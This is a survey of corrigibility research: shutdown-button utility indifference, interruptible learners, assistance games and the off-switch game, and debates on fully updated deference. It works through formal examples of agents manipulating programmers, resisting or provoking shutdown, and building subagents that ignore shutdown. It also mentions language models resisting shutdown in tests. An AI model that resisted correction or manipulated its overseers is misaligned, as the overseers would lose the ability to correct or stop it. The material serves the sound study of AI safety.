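*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, examined whether indifference could make an agent accept shutdown. MIRI released the paper in October 2014, and the authors presented it at a workshop in January 2015. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had suggested the word "corrigible" in a comment on Yudkowsky's Facebook page in May 2014. Yudkowsky later remembered coining it himself, but credited Miles after seeing the comment again.

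For Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists correction and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

"Corrigibility" (2015) argued that uncertainty about the right utility function isn't enough to make an agent accept shutdown or changes to its goals. It also rejected adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the definition of deception doesn't cover. It compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. The aim was an agent that never has a reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers.

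Their model reduces correction to a shutdown button and three steps. The agent takes an action, a1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. The programmers have written a utility function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. The problem is to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

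1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest approach gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff c for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's normal action is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the programmers press it half the time. A manipulative action, such as hiding a fault, is worth 9 if nobody presses the button but reduces the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected utilities are 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c for the normal action and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c for the manipulative one, so the agent manipulates whenever c is below 7.75.

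A high payoff causes the opposite problem. Suppose another action is also worth 9 but alarms the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9. Its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is higher than the normal action's whenever c is above 10.25. An agent that can't reach its own button might do serious harm to make someone press it.

Setting c to 10 removes both incentives here, because shutting down is then worth as much as carrying on. But the right value of c changes with the agent's circumstances. If the agent wins a lottery, carrying on becomes worth more than 10, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown. After a setback, it has a reason to seek shutdown. The easier manipulation becomes, the more closely c has to match the value the agent expects from carrying on.

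Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on Armstrong's method. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives U_S plus a compensating term that depends on its first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Suppose a clean shutdown has a U_S of 1. The compensation is 9 after the normal action and 8 after the manipulative one, so the normal action is worth 10 and the manipulative one 9, whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore chooses the normal action. If the programmers then press the button, it shuts down, because the compensation, f(a1), is already fixed and only U_S depends on what it does next. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent won't give up any U_N merely to change the chance of a press. Until it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like a U_N-maximiser that believes nobody will.

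That last property causes trouble when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery. A version that stops the machines on command has a U_N of 99.9 and a U_S of 0. A version that ignores the command saves a little effort, so its U_N is 100, but its U_S is −1,000 because the machines keep running after a shutdown. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives compensation of 1,100 for the dangerous version, so it values that version at 100 whether or not they press it. It therefore chooses the dangerous version over the safe one, which it values at 99.9. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the saving and however bad the failed shutdown.

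They thought this would be hard to fix, because the compensation that makes the agent indifferent to shutdown also rewards it for ruining the shutdown. They said Armstrong's version avoids this failure but makes agents take bad gambles. Armstrong was less sure that the fix would be hard, and listed unsafe subagents among the problems that a small change to the method might solve. It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its successors obedient. An agent that puts unlimited effort into this might use all its resources checking them repeatedly.

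The compensation also allows the agent to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss gives a U_N of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10. The compensation guarantees the same amount after a press, so building the arm is worth 10. The coin is still just as likely to land tails, but the agent's formula no longer counts the U_N of 0 that tails gives.

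An agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it can't reach the shutdown button, it might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing outcome so that the programmers press the button. It also has a reason to interfere with people who would shut it down after what it regards as good news.

Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable. The formula covers only cases in which nobody presses the button. They suggested asking instead what would have happened in the case at hand if nobody had pressed it. Armstrong's 2010 correction similarly compares worlds with the same history up to X. If the arm sends a shutdown signal after tails, the agent receives the value of a blocked signal after tails, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

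Even with a perfect way of combining the two functions, the programmers would still have to write U_S. If an agent were shut down while constructing a building, stopping its machines at once might endanger people, but dismantling the building first could keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

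### Interrupting a learning agent

In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which deals with the narrower question of whether repeated interruptions distort what a reinforcement learner learns. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 6 or fetch a box from the yard for a reward of 10. Half the time, an operator overrides the robot in the yard and sends it back inside with no reward.

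Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rates an action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next. It therefore rates going to the yard at 10 (ignoring discounting), however often the operator intervenes. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if the operator forces it. It rates the yard at 5 and learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also showed how to make an ideal learner with unlimited computing power safely interruptible in deterministic environments.

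These results concern what the agent learns in the long run, and they assume that interruptions are not part of its task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. The agent in the 2015 model, however, knows about its shutdown button and can account for it in its plans.

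### Later proposals and what they cost

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, returned to indifference and constructed a safety layer for utility maximisers of any capability. The layer uses a compensating term much like the one from 2015. Holtman proved that the layer meets a list of requirements, mostly from the 2015 paper, in a large class of "non-hostile" universes. The compensation doesn't give the agent a reason to preserve the button, so Holtman proposed building the surroundings so that pressing or disabling the button would take substantial resources. The guarantee therefore depends partly on engineers making interference resource-intensive, which is harder when the agent is more capable.

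*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about why it is difficult to design agents that accept shutdown. The theorems suggest that agents meeting a few harmless-looking conditions will often act to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, or to make them press it, even when doing so leaves the agents worse off in other ways. In 2025, Thornley proposed that agents should decide as if they could not affect how long they will keep running, so that they see no benefit in resisting shutdown.

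Hudson objects that very unlikely events can then dominate the agent's choices. Suppose one plan gives the agent a one-in-two chance of running for a year and earns 10 if it does, while another gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance and earns 12 if it does. If the plans are otherwise equal, an agent that treats both chances as one half picks the second. Soares and colleagues found similar bad gambles in indifferent agents.

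Hudson's own method lets the agent choose, with every action, whether to accept or reject changes to its goal. The method estimates how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent rejected all changes. The agent immediately receives that estimate as its reward whether it accepts or rejects changes, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting them. The agent ignores later rewards, but the estimate already includes the action's long-run effects.

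Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for its task and loses 1 if it first unplugs its off switch. If the robot could reject a shutdown without losing any reward, unplugging the switch would be a waste. The transformed rewards are therefore 10 + δ for doing the task and accepting shutdown, and 9 + δ for unplugging the switch and accepting shutdown, so the robot leaves the switch alone and accepts shutdown.

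Hudson proved that this meets every requirement from 2015 except the one about successors, without making the agent worse at its original goal while nobody asks for a change. An extension covers successors, but designers have to identify and heavily penalise the actions that create incorrigible ones. They also have to give the agent a working means of refusing correction and rely on the bonus to stop the agent from using it. The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking a correction in some other way if it can do so without penalty, so designers must penalise interference here too.

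Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds. In the first, agents heading to a goal could disable tiles that sent legitimate or illegitimate shutdown commands. Agents trained with the transformed reward usually disabled only the illegitimate tile, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, an agent earned rewards for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. Agents trained with the transformed reward behaved most like an agent trained without such changes. Agents given a large bonus for being corrected also did fairly well, but they often ignored ripe fruit to seek out a correction. Hudson has not shown that the method works in large language models.

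In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper, Nayebi claims to have designed an agent that meets all five requirements. Its utility is a weighted sum of five parts. In descending order of weight, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can compensate for a safety violation. Nayebi also proves that no single ordinary reward function can meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can tamper with its rewards and some catastrophes earn positive reward.

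The proof is most convincing for a single decision. For longer tasks, it assumes that each of three safety margins exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible reward. One margin is smaller than the weight on avoiding side effects, while M is more than four times that weight, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. The agent would then value a reward two steps away at less than one eightieth of an immediate one, which rules out most long-term planning. Nayebi also assumes that agents pass their values on to any agents they create, and the paper doesn't offer a ready-made method for language models. If an attacker rewrites an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though it is feasible to check a limited number of steps.

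MIRI's researchers remain pessimistic. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints parts of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The supplement describes corrigibility as "anti-natural", because the thinking that gets an agent past obstacles to a goal also helps it get past its programmers' restrictions. According to the supplement, MIRI held workshops with mathematicians on the shutdown problem, and nobody came up with a really good idea. It also calls the focus on shutdown unfortunate and suggests the name "preference-learning problem" instead, because the hard part is getting an agent to let one more observation of humans change its preferences. Agents that remove the learning mechanism or manipulate their teachers fail in the same way.

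The 2015 theorems show that particular constructions fail, not that every construction must, so they don't fully support this pessimism. Commenters on the reprinted passages also objected that people and language models often don't behave like utility maximisers, so problems found in models of utility maximisers may not apply to them. Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests, but researchers disagree about whether they were protecting their goals or were confused by conflicting instructions.

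## A game in which the robot must learn the human's reward

By 2014, Russell was describing the danger of capable machines in much the same terms as MIRI. In a comment on the website Edge.org, he warned about badly specified goals and expected capable machines to protect themselves, as Omohundro had predicted, and to acquire resources. He also noted that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. He wanted AI researchers to stop pursuing intelligence alone and aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

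The two groups soon shared an agenda and some funders. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, issued an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell wrote the final version of the document behind it with Dewey, by then at FHI, and the physicist Max Tegmark. Published in AI Magazine in 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a way for machines to learn values and called for work on corrigible systems. That summer, the institute's announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, named 37 teams that would share about $7 million from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Three of the projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were about learning preferences from behaviour, and another project was at MIRI. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) announced a grant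 of $5,555,550 over five years for Berkeley to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

### What the players know and want

In June 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a Berkeley team that included Russell and Abbeel, proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). They identified two flaws in using plain IRL to give a robot human values. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who wants coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of maximising the human's reward easily fixes this.

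The second flaw is harder to fix. Ordinary IRL assumes the person is simply performing the task well, but watching an efficient performance may not teach the robot much. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first cups are bad.

A CIRL game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state that depend on both players' actions. It also has a discount factor and a reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and a hidden parameter, θ. The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from a known distribution. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, but the robot can't observe it.

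Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human benefits if the robot makes better choices later, and so has a reason to give up some reward now to teach it. The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to learn, so designers don't have to add teaching or learning as separate goals. In an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, an assistant also inferred a hidden goal, but the model treated the human as part of the environment, which left out the human's reason to teach.

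In most cooperative games with private information, finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. In CIRL, the only private information is θ. One can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ, tells the robot what to do, and gives the human a rule, such as "make staples if θ is below 0.4, and paperclips otherwise". The human's action then reveals something about θ.

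The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose single agent can't see the whole state. The number of hidden states is only the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot sees what the coordinator sees, so they have the same belief about θ (a probability for each value). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only this belief and the current state, without remembering the events that led to the belief.

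The problem can still be very large. If the human has three possible actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 3^10 = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. The result also assumes that both players follow a plan they agreed on in advance, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that this is unrealistic for people.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

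Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot that assumes it is watching such an expert can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It will learn nothing more, so its best policy is to act on its average estimate of θ, 0.25. At that value, 90 staples would be worth 67.5 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so it makes 90 staples, which are really worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9.

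If the human makes one of each instead, the two are worth 1.00 together. The robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second.

The same comparison shows when teaching is worthwhile. Starting with two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Starting with one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The human should make two staples only if 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. In between, one of each is better, whereas the expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot's responses are still best if it knows that the human is teaching.

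Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that a human's best response to a robot running IRL can violate IRL's assumption about demonstrations. If every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the average total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the human's choice for only about 11% of the possible values.

They also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, then the robot starts from a random position and steers itself. The reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features of the robot's position. In each condition, they sampled 500 sets of weights and used the same ones for expert demonstrations and for teaching. The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

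In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond its location. The teaching algorithm chose a path by weighing its reward against how closely its feature totals matched those the robot would expect from someone with the true weights. This path visited both areas of high reward. Across the experiment, robots that had been taught made more accurate estimates than robots that had watched an expert, and lost less reward through their errors. Teaching improved accuracy more with 3 features than with 10.

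The results also depended on how rational the robot assumed the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot expected occasional mistakes, and some noise had helped in the two-state world too. A robot that expects purely random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. A program played the human throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would teach.

### When uncertainty makes a robot defer

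Soares and colleagues objected to relying on uncertainty, and gave the example of programmers who tell a machine to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. The programmers expect that if it does something alarming, they can say they are dissatisfied. The machine would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them. Its uncertainty about which drug is better doesn't help, because the mistake is in the rule it uses to judge what is better.

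In November 2016, the Berkeley team published *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In its model, uncertainty does give a robot a reason to accept shutdown. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, which is worth 0, or it can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

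Suppose the robot assigns a 0.7 probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4. If the robot waits, and the human always allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7(1 − e) − 3e = 7 − 10e. This is more than 4 only if e is below 0.3. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot gains by deferring only if the human's error rate is below the probability that the action is harmful. If the robot learns more and that probability falls to 1%, it gains by deferring only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool.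 The car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

They derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the human's choices track the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch were pressed at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, extended the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

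Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it defer more but choose worse, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. The human also needs to know enough to judge the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot with private information may resist shutdown even if it shares the human's goals. For example, it may know that an action is safe when the human would mistakenly veto it.

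### Disagreement about wrong models

The argument for deference assumes that the robot interprets the evidence correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a study supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) examined what happens if it doesn't. In one game, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the robot calculate the action's value as 2 + 52θ. This incorrect value is more than 1 whether θ is 0 or 1, so nothing the human reveals about θ will change the robot's choice.

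In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain even when everything goes well. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects more reward from ignoring it. A button that forces the robot to stop does help, because the human can then expect 0.9 by choosing the safe action and shutting down a faulty robot. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down instead of doing its job. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises the reward.

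Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a robot without such bugs. He published much of his work on alignment on the website Arbital, whose *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct but believes that people act on the right one. If people try to shut it down, it may prefer letting them pursue their values to pursuing a compromise between the functions it still considers possible. But it would prefer even more to prevent the shutdown, learn which function is correct and maximise that one.

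Suppose the compromise would score 40, shutting the AI down and leaving people to act on their own would score 60, and letting the AI learn before it acts would score 95. The AI then prefers shutdown to the compromise, but prefers staying on and learning to both. It can foresee this before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Making the right function impossible to learn from people's behaviour doesn't help, because the AI would then have no reason to defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap. In their game, the robot's only source of information is the human's decision about the switch, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

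The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) quotes Russell and Yudkowsky debating the objection. Russell replied that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so the robot should announce it and wait unless it is certain they will agree. They might object, for instance, if the robot was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. He saw no problem with continuing to observe if it was guaranteed to be harmless.

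He also argued that an AI would become certain of terrible values only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better possibility. In slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute, Russell had recommended starting with a broad range of possible human values and making the agent cautious. He told the blog that even if the range left out the true utility function, an AI that maximised one 0.1% different could still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had.

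Yudkowsky answered that an AI will stop learning, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects further evidence not to be worth the effort of getting it. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the AI with values far from human ones, and that the AI would then resist correction. An AI with a perfect rule would also not let people correct it, although they wouldn't need to.

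Their main disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could settle on a badly wrong model of human values that further evidence wouldn't fix. Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 theorem gives Yudkowsky some support, because it implies that a wrong assumption about human error may go uncorrected however much behaviour the AI observes, though it doesn't show that the result must be disastrous. However, Russell's 0.1% measures the loss to people, and Carey's sign error shows that a tiny coding mistake can cause a much larger loss. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that if Isaiah Berlin was right that some values can't be measured on a common scale, there is no true utility function for the robot to learn.

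### Solving larger games

CIRL games, now usually called assistance games, are also hard to solve. In 2018, Dhruv Malik and colleagues found a much faster method that relies on the human already knowing θ. For any plan by the robot, it can find the human's best action separately for each value of θ. With three actions and ten values, it compares 30 combinations instead of 59,049 rules.

The games that researchers solved were still small, with about ten or fewer possible reward parameters and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, raised the number to about 10^400 in a game based on Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a structure without being told the design. The method combines planning with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and goals. In a study with people, the assistant reduced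 the number of actions they needed to finish building. But all 10^400 possibilities are goals for a building game, so the result doesn't show that designers can write a prior broad enough to include human values.

Two papers from July 2026 give stronger guarantees for more limited problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that even with a shortcut like Malik and colleagues', planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it is working. It gives an exact solution for cases in which the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* presents efficient algorithms that guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that most computer scientists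 believe have none.
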